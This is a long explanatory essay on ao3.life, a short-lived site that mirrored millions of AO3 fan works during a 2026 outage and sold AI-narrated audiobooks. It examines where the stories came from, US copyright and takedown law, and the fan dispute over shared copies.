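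The creator compared the bundles to sprite sheets. Game developers combine many small pictures, such as the frames of a walking character, into one large image, and the game shows only the part it needs. Similarly, a website can fetch only the part it needs from a bundle of e-books with a range request, a standard way of requesting part of a file from a server. Video players use the same method when somebody skips to the middle of a film.

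Here is an illustration with made-up sizes. Suppose a bundle holds three e-books, one after another:

| E-book | Size in bytes | Position in the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 0 to 299,999 |
| B | 500,000 | 300,000 to 799,999 |
| C | 200,000 | 800,000 to 999,999 |

The site records these positions. When a reader asks for B, the site requests bytes 300,000 to 799,999, and the server sends only those. The reader gets an ordinary EPUB and never sees the bundle. The saving is small with three e-books, but a bundle of 250 at the same average size would be about 83 megabytes, and the reader would still download only half a megabyte.

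Bundles make it harder to remove a story at a writer's request. The quick way to remove B is to delete its entry from the search index, which stops visitors from finding it but leaves the text in storage. To delete the text too, the site has to write a new bundle without B and correct the position of C. The creator wrote that removals covered the search index, the storage and the site, but didn't explain what happened to the bundles. Writers could check that a story no longer appeared in the site's search results, but couldn't check whether it was still on the server.

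### How much of the work AI did

News reports presented ao3.life as an AI project, and the creator's account partly supports this. The creator described AI agents finding copies and helping with the removal requests that writers soon began to email.

Ordinary code did most of the processing even for removal requests. The creator used pattern matching to extract usernames, links and AO3's work numbers from the emails. This works well when an email links to a story, but it would be little use for an ambiguous request such as "please remove everything I wrote before I changed my name". The creator passed requests like this to the agents, and has not said how often the agents handled them correctly.

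The narration was certainly AI, because the site advertised it and the creator later called the results "AI Slop audiobooks". It is less clear whether AI also wrote the site's code. Cole described it as "vibe coded", but the creator did not use the term or say who or what wrote the code. Cole is probably right, since 16 hours is very little time for one person to write a site like this by hand. But the creator also relied heavily on existing software for the search, the web pages and the switching between copies, which a good programmer can put together quickly.

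The creator wrote "I did it all by myself", presumably meaning without other people. Prada refers to "the team" behind the site, but names nobody else and may just be wording it loosely. Some Reddit users suspected a company or a criminal gang. The creator denied both, but admitted to one doubter that they had no way to prove it.

### Where the stories came from

AO3 had been offline for three days when the creator started, so the stories had to come from copies that somebody had made earlier.

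On 2 November, while ao3.life was still up, *A Scam Website Is Trying To Cash In On AO3 Outage* (Parrish, 2026) suggested that the site had scraped a stored copy of AO3's web pages. Parrish based this on reports from users who had found old versions of their stories on the site, along with stories they had deleted or made private. In the apology, the creator named shared drives, Google Docs and older datasets as the sources.

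These explanations overlap, since a dataset of AO3 stories is a kind of cached copy, made by saving AO3's pages. Old versions and deleted stories fit either explanation, because any copy made before an edit or deletion still has the earlier text.

Drafts are better evidence. AO3 shows an unpublished draft only to its writer, so a stored copy of AO3's public pages would not include any. But many writers work in Google Docs and share a link with a friend who checks the chapter before they post it. If the document is set to open for anyone with the link, an agent that comes across the link can open it too. During the outage, some writers had also given readers links to their working documents. In the FAQ, the creator gave Google Docs links and drives that people had shared on Twitter as the likely source of the drafts, which is much more convincing than a cached copy of AO3 alone.

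Very old stories must have come from another source. In the same FAQ, the creator wrote that the older stories came from an "arcane dataset from years ago", but did not name it. One candidate is the April 2025 AO3 dataset, which covered the site's whole history. According to Fanlore, its uploader also kept it outside Hugging Face. But that dataset was only 18 months old at the time, so the creator may have meant an earlier scrape.

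The size of the catalogue also suggests that datasets supplied most of it. To collect 15.8 million works in 40 hours, the creator's system would have had to add an average of about 110 a second, or nearly three a second on each virtual machine. A computer can do this when unpacking one large file, but agents that have to find a folder, open it and work out what is inside would be far slower. The creator called the drives and Google Docs "a major source", and they may well have supplied most of the newer stories and nearly all the drafts, but they can hardly have supplied most of the catalogue.

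The April 2025 dataset held about 12.6 million works, so even if the creator used all of it, another 3.2 million are unexplained. Some may have been duplicates, because a popular story could appear in the dataset and in a dozen folders. The creator may also have found another large scrape.

### How a locked story could get out

Writers were most upset about locked stories, because they had taken the one precaution AO3 offers. A locked story could have reached ao3.life in two ways without anybody breaking into AO3.

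The simpler explanation is that the writer locked the story too late. Many writers locked their stories only after hearing about the 2025 dataset, which already contained them.

The other way involves a reader with an account. Suppose a writer posts a story in January 2026 and locks it from the first day. A bot without an account gets only a request to log in, but a reader with an account can download the story from AO3 as an ordinary EPUB, then copy it and open it anywhere without logging in. On 30 October the reader adds the file to a shared folder to help other fans through the outage, and somebody posts the folder's link on X. On 1 November an agent follows the link and downloads everything in the folder. The agent doesn't need an AO3 account to do this, and it probably cannot detect that the story was ever locked.

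The writer who complained on Bluesky that all their locked work was on the clone didn't say in the post when they had locked it. If the stories had once been public, a single scrape could have caught all of them. If they had always been locked, readers must have downloaded and shared every one, which is possible for a popular writer but seems less likely.

A third possibility, which worried people at the time, was that the stories came from whoever was behind AO3's security incident. A thief with a copy of AO3's database could also have had locked stories and drafts. The creator wrote that they had no connection to AO3, the OTW or "anyone that breached AO3". The old versions that users found support this denial, because a copy stolen in late October would have had the latest text. They don't prove it, since a site that mixes many sources could include some stolen files, but nothing made public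 so far suggests that the stories came from AO3's own database.

### Free stories and paid audiobooks

The homepage of ao3.life advertised "AO3, saved before it slips away", though the OTW had already said that AO3's stories were safe. Reading a story on the site and downloading it as an EPUB were both free, whereas users of WordStream, the 2024 audiobook app, had been asked to pay halfway through the first chapter.

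The site charged for listening. Its homepage offered an AI voice that would read any story aloud "when your eyes get tired", and Cole reports that the first three minutes were free. Narrators often read about 150 words a minute, so the free portion would cover about 450 words. A 130,000-word story, like the *Pokémon* one that Ren had left unfinished when AO3 closed, would last more than 14 hours.

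The site probably generated the audio when somebody pressed play, as the Lore.fm app had done with links that listeners pasted in. The creator almost certainly did not record the audiobooks in advance, because narrating 15.8 million stories would have taken far more time and money than the project had. Generating audio on demand would have put every story in the catalogue on sale from the start, without anyone at the site choosing it or asking its writer.

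On a page titled "Authors get paid here", the site promised writers 91% of the money and said it would keep 9% for "narration and processing". Writers did not need an ao3.life account to earn, and the site said it would hold unclaimed shares indefinitely. Cole describes the 91% as a share of the profits, Parrish as a share of the proceeds. Writers would be owed a share of the proceeds on every sale, but a share of the profits only once the site had covered its costs.

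The site had set its terms and started selling before most writers knew it existed, though 91% is a very high share. To collect the money, according to Parrish, a writer had to email the site from the address linked to their AO3 account. This would have given the site a private email address to go with the pseudonym, and it would presumably have needed payment details too. Parrish told writers not to do it and called the arrangement a phishing attempt, meaning a trick to get personal information. The creator denied this and said they had not asked for personal data.

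Even a writer who trusted the site had good reason to refuse the 91%. Writers who accepted it would be earning money from characters that a studio or novelist owned, and could no longer say that somebody else had sold the story against their wishes. Cliff Weitzman of WordStream had made a similar mistake when he proposed letting listeners tip the writers.

### Eleven sales

The creator said that 126,592 unique users visited within 24 hours of the launch and that the site sold "like 11 audiobooks". That is about one sale for every 11,500 visitors. The creator was apologising for the business and so had a reason to understate its sales, but even a hundred times as many would be only about one for every 115 visitors.

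The number of visitors is also weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Websites usually count browsers or devices, so a person who used a phone and then a laptop could count twice, and bots may have added to the total. Many visitors were probably writers who had heard about the site on social media and wanted to see if their work was on it. When the creator asked visitors in a survey whether the site made them happy, 3,184 said yes and 3,057 said no. About one visitor in 20 answered, and those who felt strongly were presumably the most likely to respond, but the result suggests that a large part of the audience had not come to buy anything.

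Visitors who did want to read had little reason to pay, because the text was free and phones and browsers can read it aloud. The site was also open for only a day, which gave people little time to decide whether to spend money on an unfamiliar website that used AO3's name.

The creator said they charged because servers are expensive. "I doubt anyone knows how expensive it is to run a server like this", they wrote, and mentioned terabytes of traffic. Further down the same page, they told a Reddit user that the total cost of running the website "wasn't an insane amount of money". They put it at under $200, which works out to less than a fifth of a cent per visitor.

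The two statements are less contradictory than they look. The creator had paid $200 for about 40 hours, while the OTW was warning that AO3 could be offline for up to four weeks. At that rate, four weeks would have cost about $3,400, a lot for one person to spend on a free website. But much of the early spending may have gone on collecting and converting the stories, and would not have recurred. It is also unclear whether the $200 included the AI agents, since the creator was talking about the cost of running the website.

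The promise to writers is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If the site gave writers 91% of each sale, it would have needed more than $2,200 in sales to recover $200 from its 9%. With 11 sales, each audiobook would have had to cost about $200. The site also said the 9% was for narration and processing, which would have left little or nothing for the servers. So the audiobooks could have kept the site running only if it sold many more of them or spent money it had promised to hold for writers. The creator said they had meant to keep the writers' money until the writers got in touch, and admitted that the plan was "not very thought out".

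The creator has not said what an audiobook cost, so the site's income is unknown. At a hypothetical price of $10, the 11 sales would have brought in $110, of which writers would have been owed about $100. Nobody has reported that any writer was paid or any buyer refunded.

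## How writers got the site taken down and what the law gave them

Most of the writers who contacted ao3.life seem to have wanted their stories removed rather than a share of the audiobook money. The creator counted more than 2,000 removal requests in the day or so that the site was public.

Nobody else has published a count. The creator wrote that they had "facilitated" the requests, which could mean they had dealt with all of them or only received them. Some were probably formal legal notices, and others may have been just angry emails with a link.

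### Monday 2 November

News of the site spread through Reddit, Bluesky and X. JSA Lowe, the fandom scholar following the outage, told Minkel that the speed of events had amazed her most, though perhaps it shouldn't have, because fandom "never sleeps".

Many people reported the site to the OTW, whose volunteers were still dealing with the security incident. A moderator of Reddit's AO3 forum posted the reply the OTW was sending to these reports. In it, the OTW said it was aware of the site and was taking action, but asked for patience because "the legal system is much slower than online life". It did not say what action it was taking.

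It was right about the speed. Parrish quoted the message in an article published at 21:30 UTC on Monday, while ao3.life was still up. At 08:49 UTC on Tuesday, Cole reported that the site had closed on Monday evening. The site therefore closed within about 11 hours of Parrish's article, before most courts could have opened a case.

The creator replaced the site with an apology. They wrote that they had never meant to hurt writers and that taking the site down was the best way to show they were sorry. On the same page they answered about 20 comments from Reddit, mostly in a line or two. One answer was just "Gone forever", apparently about the site, and in another they admitted that they had rushed in without acknowledging "the nuances of fanfics and their legality". In the technical summary, they called the project "really fun" and wrote that the urgency had made them feel "really cool".

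### Proving who wrote a story

According to the ao3.life homepage, writers could email the site to have a story removed. They also had to prove that the story was theirs, which Cole says meant leaving a note on their AO3 profile. While AO3 was offline, writers could not add a note and the creator could not read one.

Parrish reports that writers had to send an email from the address linked to their AO3 account, whether they wanted a removal or a payment. The creator may have accepted either kind of proof, or changed the rule during the day.

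Writers could at least send an email during the outage, but it would have proved very little, because AO3 does not normally show writers' email addresses and the creator had nothing to compare it with. Only somebody with AO3's user database could have matched addresses to accounts, and the OTW had just said it could not rule out that somebody had stolen the database. This must have made the request look more sinister, though the creator probably had not thought it through.

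The request could also be risky for the writer. For example, a teacher who writes explicit stories under a pseudonym might have opened her AO3 account years ago with an email address that contains her surname. To get her stories removed, she would have to send a stranger an email that showed both her surname and her pseudonym.

In practice the creator may have dropped the check. Their technical summary explains how the site handled the emails but mentions no step for confirming who sent them. If there was none, anyone could have had another writer's story removed. Most of the writers would probably have accepted that risk.

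### Was it phishing?

Parrish called the site "an elaborate phishing/doxxing attempt" and credited the idea to many social media users. Doxxing means publishing someone's real identity or address.

The suspicion was reasonable because the site used AO3's name and offered writers unexpected money in return for a private email address. AO3's users had also seen a lot of scams. In spam guidance updated in March 2026, AO3 told them never to give an email address to a commenter who asked for one. The guidance described fake comments in which people posing as OTW volunteers claimed there had been a data breach, and other comments that blamed hackers for an outage that March. In 2015, AO3 had warned that Ebooks Tree, the site that charged for links to AO3's download files, might exist to collect credit card details.

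The creator denied the charge, writing that emails are "a normal part of any takedown process" and asking one Reddit user whether people knew what phishing was. A formal notice under US law does have to include contact details, but any working email address will do. A site with no connection to AO3 had no obvious use for the address linked to an AO3 account.

None of the reports on the site describes a request for a password or any later misuse of a writer's address. The charge is therefore based on how the site looked, with the creator's word against it. A scammer would probably not have closed a successful site after a day, but by then the creator had received up to 2,000 emails, many of which must have connected a private address with a pseudonym. The creator didn't say in the apology what happened to those emails. Parrish's advice not to write to the site was sensible whether or not it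 was a scam, though writers who followed it had to leave their stories on the site.

### What a fan writer owns

In the United States, a writer gets copyright automatically by writing something original down. This applies to fan fiction too, according to AO3's 2020 advice on unauthorised apps. Fan writers own what they add, such as the plot, the dialogue and any characters they invent, but not the settings they borrow or existing characters such as Hermione Granger.

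Writers also keep this copyright when they post on AO3. They give AO3 a non-exclusive licence, which is permission to show the story. Only the owner of a right, or somebody with an exclusive licence to it, can sue over it, and so the OTW told writers in both 2015 and 2020 that it could not send copyright notices for them. (It did send one to Hugging Face in 2025, but it is unclear on what basis.)

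The OTW's view of what writers own is common but open to challenge. A derivative work adapts an existing one, as a translation, sequel or film version does. Normally, only the copyright owner of the original may make one or allow someone else to. When a work uses copyrighted material, Section 103(a) of the US Copyright Act denies copyright to "any part of the work in which such material has been used unlawfully".

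Congress wanted to stop infringers from profiting from their infringement. According to a legislative note reproduced by OpenJurist, the parts of the work that don't infringe keep their protection. This is easy to apply to a poetry anthology whose editor forgot to get permission for one poem, because the editor can still claim the rest. It is much harder to apply to a story in which Hermione appears on every page, because the borrowed material is difficult to separate from the rest.

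*Anderson v. Stallone* shows that a writer who uses someone else's characters without permission can be left with no copyright in the work. After seeing *Rocky III* in 1982, Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page outline for a fourth film, hoping to sell it to the studio. When *Rocky IV* came out, he sued Sylvester Stallone and others for using his ideas. In 1989 a federal court in California ruled that no part of the outline had copyright protection, because Anderson had used the Rocky characters without permission and they appeared throughout.

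If a court treated a fan story the same way, its writer could not use copyright to stop a stranger from selling it. The decision came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it, but it still has influence. 404 Media mentions a writer who sold his own *Lord of the Rings* book and then sued the Tolkien estate, claiming that Amazon's television series had taken his idea. The estate sued him back, and in 2023 a California court dismissed his case on much the same grounds as Anderson's.

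Unlike most fan writers, however, both men were trying to make money. Section 103(a) applies only to unlawful borrowing, so it doesn't cover fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the original, how much the new work takes and whether it harms the original's market. AO3 maintains that a transformative story, meaning one that adds new expression or a different perspective, needs no permission from the original's creator.

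In *Friendly Fire*, Weiler (2025) agrees and points out that no US court has ever ruled against non-commercial, transformative fan fiction. This is limited reassurance, because hardly any fan writers have had such a case decided. Rights holders could usually get their way with a threat. Weiler quotes a lawyer for the novelist Anne Rice warning fan writers that "she has the money to make you stop". Weiler also calls the condition that a story be transformative enough a "massive 'if'". That condition may have become harder to meet since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against Andy Warhol's foundation over a portrait of Prince and made clear that new expression is not always enough when the new work serves the same commercial purpose as the old one.

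The most useful precedent for a fan writer facing a reseller is probably a 2015 ruling by a federal appeals court in New York. Jaime Keeling had written a stage parody of the film *Point Break* in which a member of the audience plays Keanu Reeves's part. A producer kept staging it without paying her, and argued that nobody could own copyright in an unauthorised adaptation. The court rejected this argument and held that the parody was fair use, so Keeling owned the copyright in what she had added to the film. A serious romance about Hermione is not a parody and might be harder to defend as fair use, but a court that accepted it as fair use would have good reason to protect its writer too.

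The creator of ao3.life could have tried the producer's argument, but to win they would have had to show that the stories on their site infringed the rights of film studios and bestselling novelists, who could then have sued the creator.

### Which rights the site used

Section 106 of the Copyright Act lists what only a copyright owner may do or allow. Assuming the writers own their stories, ao3.life did nearly everything on the list.

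| What ao3.life did | The writer's right |
|---|---|
| Saved the stories and converted them to EPUB | To make copies |
| Offered the EPUBs for download | To distribute copies |
| Showed the text on its web pages | To display the work in public |
| Turned the text into an audio file | To make copies, and perhaps derivative works |
| Streamed the audio to listeners | To perform the work in public |

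The AI voice makes little difference because, under the Act, performing a work includes reciting it "by means of any device or process". A writer who lets everybody read a story for free on AO3 can still refuse to let another site copy it.

The site's creator could also have claimed fair use, but the claim would have been much weaker than the writers' because the site copied whole stories unchanged and charged for the audio. Using drafts would have been especially hard to defend, since the Supreme Court has held that publishing someone's work before they do weighs against fair use.

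### How a takedown notice works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives copyright owners a way to get something removed without suing. Fan writers have often been on the receiving end. *DMCA vs. Fair Use*, a post on the Michigan Technology Law Review's website, describes how rights holders can use it to have fan fiction removed from sites such as AO3 and FanFiction.Net. On 2 November, writers could use it themselves. The steps are as follows:

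1. The writer finds the copy and notes its web address. A single notice can list many stories, so a writer with 60 of them does not need to send 60 emails.
2. The writer identifies the original. AO3's template asks for a link to an authorised version on AO3, Tumblr or elsewhere. During the outage an AO3 link would not open, but the law only requires the writer to identify the work, and a title and username could do that.
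3. The writer signs the notice and gives contact details. AO3's template accepts a pseudonym as the signature, although some companies insist on a legal name.
4. The writer states in good faith that nobody with the right to do so has authorised the copy. They also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they are entitled to act for the copyright owner. AO3's own policy warns that anyone who knowingly makes a false claim may be liable for it.
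5. The writer sends the notice to the company's designated agent, the person it has named to the US Copyright Office to receive them.
6. The company removes the copy promptly and tells the user who posted it. That user can send a counter-notice. The company then puts the copy back after 10 to 14 business days unless the writer has gone to court.

ao3.life was asking for more proof than a formal notice needs. The law accepts the writer's sworn statement in place of a note on a profile or an email from a particular address.

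A writer who sends a notice can still lose some privacy. AO3 forwards the information in a notice to the person whose work it has removed, and other companies often do the same. The creator of ao3.life had put everything on the site, so an email to the site went straight to the person who had copied the story.

Writers could partly avoid this by sending their notices to the company that hosted the site. A hosting company has much more to lose than a teenager with a new website, and usually has staff to handle such complaints. If the host was American, it would not matter where the site's owner lived. Fans had tried this during the WordStream affair, but neither Cole nor Parrish mentions anyone complaining to ao3.life's host.

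### Why the safe harbour would not have protected ao3.life

Companies respond to DMCA notices because the same law protects them if they do. Without that protection, a site that accepts public uploads could owe damages every time a user uploaded somebody else's work. Section 512 of the Copyright Act contains several "safe harbours", which limit what a company has to pay. The one in section 512(a) covers companies that only carry data, such as internet providers.

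Section 512(c) covers companies that store files for other people. To qualify, they must not know about the infringement, or must remove the material quickly once they do. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that knowing includes "red flag" knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that make infringement obvious. They do not have to search for infringement, because courts have left monitoring to copyright owners. They need a designated agent and a policy for banning repeat infringers, and they can lose protection if they profit directly from infringement they can control.

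The creator removed stories quickly and may have believed that this kept the site legal. But section 512(c) applies only to material stored "at the direction of a user", and the law firm Proskauer notes that the company must prove this. The creator's AI agents, rather than users, found copies of the stories elsewhere and put them on ao3.life.

The creator would have had trouble naming somebody else as the user. The fans who uploaded files to Google Drive were Google's users, and Google could claim the safe harbour for those folders, but the fans had not asked ao3.life to store anything. The AI agents are no more promising, because they were software working on the creator's instructions. No court seems to have decided whether an AI agent can be a "user" in this sense, but it would be strange if people could escape liability by having a program do the copying.

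Users submitted nothing to ao3.life, but courts have been strict even with sites whose users did submit the material. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California ruled on a photo agency's lawsuit against LiveJournal, a blogging site once popular with fans, over pictures posted in a celebrity gossip group. Readers submitted posts to the group, and moderators chose which to publish. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether the moderators were acting for LiveJournal. If they were, the posts might not have been stored at a user's direction.

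The creator would have been safer building only the search bar they said they had wanted. Section 512(d) gives search engines and lists of links a safe harbour, so a site that linked to the shared folders and removed links on request might have qualified. Such a site would still have upset writers, and it could not have sold audiobooks of their stories without making copies.

If a site has no safe harbour, a writer can still sue it for infringement over the day a story was online, even after the site removes the story. Removal stops further copying and might persuade a judge to be lenient.

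### Why hardly anyone would sue

Chapter 5 of the Copyright Act, which appears online as Stanford's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, provides for injunctions (court orders to stop doing something), the seizure of copies, damages and legal costs. After the creator closed the site, there was little left for a court to stop.

Copyright in a story is automatic, but under section 411(a) the owner of a US work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner has to wait for the office's decision on the application. The application for a derivative work also has to identify the existing work it draws on, so a fan writer would have to state in a public record whose characters they had borrowed.

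The rule does not apply to foreign works. It is not always clear which works count as foreign, because American courts have disagreed about whether posting something online publishes it everywhere at once.

Under section 412, a court can award statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, only if the owner registered the story before the infringement began or within three months of publication. These damages are normally $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If a writer posted a story on AO3 on 1 September and ao3.life copied it on 1 November, the writer could still qualify by registering before the end of November. A writer who posted a story in 2019 and never registered it could no longer qualify.

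Almost no fan writers register their stories, so most could claim only their actual losses and the site's profits from their work. They had lost no sales, because the stories were free. The creator said that the site had sold about 11 audiobooks, so the great majority of writers had no profits to claim either. A writer could spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer and recover only the price of one audiobook, or nothing.

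The United States has had a cheaper route since 2022. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office, can award up to $30,000 and does not require a lawyer. But it cannot hear claims against people who live outside the country, and the creator says they are from India.

That would complicate an ordinary lawsuit as well. A writer would have to persuade an American court that it had authority over somebody in India, and then probably start a second case there to collect any money. The writer could instead sue in India from the start, because both countries belong to the Berne Convention, a treaty under which members protect works from each other's countries, but would need an Indian lawyer. Few people would go to that trouble over a story they had given away, especially when the defendant says they are 17.

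### The name AO3

The OTW could not claim copyright in the stories, but it had its own claim over the site's name. Trademark law protects names and logos that identify who is behind a product. A trademark case usually depends on whether the other party's use of the name is likely to confuse the public. In its 2020 advice about apps that offered AO3 stories, AO3 said the OTW used trademark law to stop app makers from misleading people into thinking their products were official.

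The trademark case against ao3.life looks fairly strong. Its address was AO3's name with a different ending, and while the real AO3 was offline, its homepage claimed to have saved it. Some visitors could easily have taken the site for a temporary replacement run by the OTW. The creator might have answered that they were only describing where the stories had first appeared, which trademark law allows. That defence is reasonable for a sentence on the homepage but weak for the web address.

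A trademark claim would also have avoided most of the difficulties writers faced. The OTW could have brought it alone, without identifying any stories or proving that fan fiction is fair use. Under a special procedure for web addresses, an independent panel can cancel an address or transfer it to the trademark owner. This usually takes about two months, though, and the creator could have moved the whole catalogue to an address without "AO3" in it. The OTW may have had such a claim in mind when it said it was taking action, but it has not confirmed this.

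### What made the creator close it

No lawsuit or court order against ao3.life has been reported. It looks as if the creator closed the site themselves. The apology appeared at the site's own address, so they evidently still controlled it, and no company seems to have cut off their service.

The creator gave several reasons for taking the site down, nearly all of them about other people's reactions. They told one Reddit user that they decided after "seeing how many people I'd upset in a day", and they also mentioned the almost evenly split survey on the site. They gave only one legal reason, in a reply about a "cease and desist action", which usually means a letter demanding that somebody stop. They wrote that it applied only to individual works "but it was a sign that I was doing something wrong". They did not say who had sent it, or whether they just meant the removal requests.

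The creator may have been more worried about being sued than they admitted, because someone apologising has a motive to talk about conscience and leave out fear. This worry would have been greater if they did not know how little most writers could have won. Server costs could also have been a reason for the shutdown, although the creator said these had come to less than $200.

Even so, public pressure probably did much more than the law to close the site. The removal requests were part of both, because a writer who sent one was using a legal right and also telling the creator directly that they objected. Legally, each request covered only the stories it named. If each of the 2,000 requests had named 50 stories, together they would have covered 100,000 works, or less than 1% of the 15.8 million that Fanlore recorded on the site. The creator had already automated most of the removals. If they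 had cared less about the criticism, they could have kept deleting stories as the emails arrived and left the rest online while the OTW's lawyers prepared a case.

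## The dispute over shared copies

AO3 stayed offline for almost two more weeks after ao3.life closed on 2 November, and readers still had plenty of other copies. Fans argued about those copies for the rest of the outage and after AO3 came back. Minkel, writing on 20 November, describes "vitriolic debates about readers versus writers" whose tone varied by platform. She thinks the underlying problem was a disconnect between the stories people missed and the people who had written them.

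### The other mirrors and folders

In the apology, the creator of ao3.life named four other mirror sites and denied any link to them. The list ended with "etc.", so there were probably more. It is unclear whether any of the four charged readers, how they handled removal requests or how long they lasted.

*Avery Pushes Archive Of Our Own Ao3 Website Backlash* (Reed, 2026) summarises a WIRED report on one large library of stories on Google Drive. Fans criticised the library soon after it opened, and a spokesperson replied that writers could ask for their work to be removed. A moderator later said on TikTok that somebody had hacked the group, and that the library was no longer accessible on 3 November. The library was presumably free, since Google Drive cannot charge people to open a folder.

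Copies also turned up on an established fan archive where users post stories, as on AO3. The archive says it removes anything posted without the writer's permission. A writer called Avery emailed both this archive and ao3.life, and her stories came down from both. Apart from her account, almost everything known about removals from ao3.life comes from the site's creator.

Avery has written fan fiction for about six years, mostly about the hockey romance *Heated Rivalry*. She told WIRED that she saw the copying as a security risk, because "one bad actor could put malware in that drive". That could happen if a folder lets anyone add files, and a reader who downloads 400 e-books won't inspect each one. An EPUB is mostly web pages packed into one file, and reading apps limit what those pages can do, so a program named to look like an e-book is probably the greater danger. Readers don't face this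 risk on AO3, which makes the download files itself.

### What a download allows

Readers who defended the folders could cite the download button, which the OTW had kept even though it helped copyists. Anyone who posted on AO3 could have known that strangers would save their work, and some writers encouraged it. One had told Cole that readers should consider downloading what they loved. If a reader may keep a story on their phone for ten years, sending it to a friend who can't open AO3 this week seems like a small further step.

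Many writers answered that permission to download is not permission to republish. AO3's rules make the same distinction by requiring the writer's consent to repost a deleted story or record a podfic. Those rules apply only on AO3, so people who shared folders elsewhere weren't breaking them, but the rules are still good evidence of what writers could reasonably expect when they posted a story.

Many cases fall between sharing a copy with one friend and running a public library of thousands of stories. Avery doesn't mind her work circulating in private drives and is happy for readers to ask her for copies, but she objects to the giant drive libraries. She seems to care about how widely a story spreads and whether anyone has asked her. Price isn't the issue, because the giant libraries were apparently free too.

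Asking takes a reader very little effort when the writer is easy to reach. But some of the readers who contacted Avery demanded to know where her stories were now available. She told WIRED that the dispute had "left a sour taste in my mouth".

Often the writer can't be reached to give permission. Some writers were active only on AO3, and many older stories are by people who have left fandom or died. Under AO3's podfic rule, if a writer doesn't reply, that counts as a refusal. If the same rule applied to mirrors, nobody could copy a dead writer's story to another site, even if AO3 had the last copy and was about to close.

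The readers' case is stronger for orphaned stories, because the writers chose to leave them online without a name when they could have deleted them. A mirror that offered only orphaned works would have upset far fewer people, but it would also have been much less useful to someone halfway through reading a serial.

### Backups and the right to delete

The best argument for making copies is that relying on one site is risky. Readers lost access to every work on AO3 on the same morning. Judd complained that "some of the most important cultural infrastructure of the century" depends on volunteers, who are now expected to keep out professional criminals. Judd also mentioned the British Library, which had still not recovered from a 2023 cyberattack.

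Fans have saved stories this way before. *My Immortal*, a famously bad *Harry Potter* story from the 2000s, is still readable only because people who had kept personal copies put them back online, according to an article on a Northeastern University website. Most of the games, fan fiction and fan art lost to closures and censorship have not been recovered, according to the same article.

The OTW had announced within a day that nobody had deleted anything from AO3, though readers had some reason to be nervous because it was still investigating. But a backup can protect stories without being public. The copies on readers' phones and laptops already protected many stories from permanent loss before anybody pooled them. Academic publishers pay for "dark archives", which store journals and open them only if the publisher stops providing them. Fans could similarly keep a closed copy of AO3 in case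 it failed permanently.

A public mirror adds something to read while the archive is unavailable. Readers badly wanted that, but going a few weeks without stories is a much weaker reason to override a writer's wishes than losing the stories permanently would be. The archive's fragility is at least as good a reason to pay for a sturdier one as it is to copy the stories, and Judd responded by asking readers to donate.

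The two sides disagree most sharply about deletion. Readers lose a story when its writer deletes it, just as they would if it disappeared in a crash, but deleting it may be the writer's only protection.

Users reported finding stories on ao3.life that they had deleted or made private. Reposting such stories can expose a writer to people who know her username. Suppose a student posts explicit stories under a username she also uses on a gaming forum. Ten years later, a colleague finds the forum account, and she deletes the stories before he finds them too. Some strangers still have copies on their hard drives, but the colleague can't search those. If a mirror site then reposts the stories under the same username and adds a search box, he can find them.

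Defenders of copying can reply that the student never really had this protection, because nobody can take back a copy once it exists. That is true, but how hard the copy is to find matters a great deal. A story saved on a thousand phones is practically invisible to everyone except their owners, while anyone can search a mirror in seconds.

They can also say that a culture, future readers and historians all lose something when writers withdraw their work. Orphaning helps because it keeps the story available but removes the writer's name. That would suit the student if her only worry was the colleague. If she had come to regret the stories themselves, she would still want them gone, and it is hard to see why strangers who wanted something to read for two weeks should be able to overrule her.

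### The creator's claim of good faith

The creator of ao3.life told one Reddit user, "I made the site in good faith". In the apology, the creator cited as evidence the attempt to share revenue with writers, the speed of the removals and the decision to close the whole site. Avery's experience supports the claim that the removals were fast. The creator also offered to help the community afterwards.

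The site's homepage makes the claim harder to accept in full. According to Cole, it read "every work belongs to its author" and gave an email address for removals. So the creator knew while the site was up that the stories belonged to other people, and expected some of them to object. The creator apparently thought that offering to remove stories was enough. Many websites rely on removal requests, but usually for material their users have uploaded.

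Fan writers had already rejected this arrangement, complaining about having to opt out of AI training in 2023 and of the audio app Lore.fm when it opened in 2024. An hour of reading about either episode would have warned the creator what to expect, but the creator was working in a hurry and may have been enjoying the technical problem too much to look.

The creator probably described their motives fairly accurately. Someone who only wanted money would have had little reason to make the text free or to close the site so soon. But good intentions did little to help a writer whose unfinished draft was on the site. She could have it removed only if she heard about the site in time and was willing to email a stranger.

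### A free mirror and a paid audiobook

According to Fansplaining, two big news stories about fan fiction in 2024 both involved someone taking the stories out of their original context and someone other than the writers profiting from them. Those news stories were presumably about the Etsy book sales and WordStream, the audiobook service. A free mirror only takes stories out of context, but ao3.life also profited from them, since it gave away the text and charged for the audio.

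Taking a story out of its context harms the writer whether or not anyone pays for the copy. She can't correct or withdraw the copy, and she doesn't hear from its readers. Fan writers get little besides readers' responses in return for their work, so when a thousand people read a story on a mirror site, the writer may lose something that matters to her even though she loses no money.

The free text on ao3.life also reached far more people than the audiobooks, which sold about 11 copies by the creator's count. For a writer who cared mainly about control, the free copies were therefore a much bigger problem, and removing the "buy" button would have done little to help.

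Selling the stories adds a different kind of wrong, because a stranger is making money from something the writer gave away. UBC Allard School of Law, discussing AI scraping, attributes fans' anger partly to the lack of consent and partly to the fact that people write fan fiction for enjoyment and without pay. The number of sales matters less here, because even one audiobook turns a story that was shared for free into a product.

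Fan work can be copied without permission or sold against custom, and either can happen without the other. A fan who records a free podfic without asking the writer breaks AO3's rules, even though nobody profits. If a writer agrees to a paid audiobook of her own story, nobody has copied it against her will, but many fans would say she has broken the custom against selling. On ao3.life, the same story could be both copied without permission and sold, which may help explain why the site drew much more anger than an ordinary shared folder.

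Writers had previously set different limits on how people could use their stories. In 2024, *Manacled*'s author let readers bind the story for personal use but objected to people selling it. Avery's complaint about the drive libraries would apply even if nobody charged for copies.

### The clone's poll and the Fansplaining form

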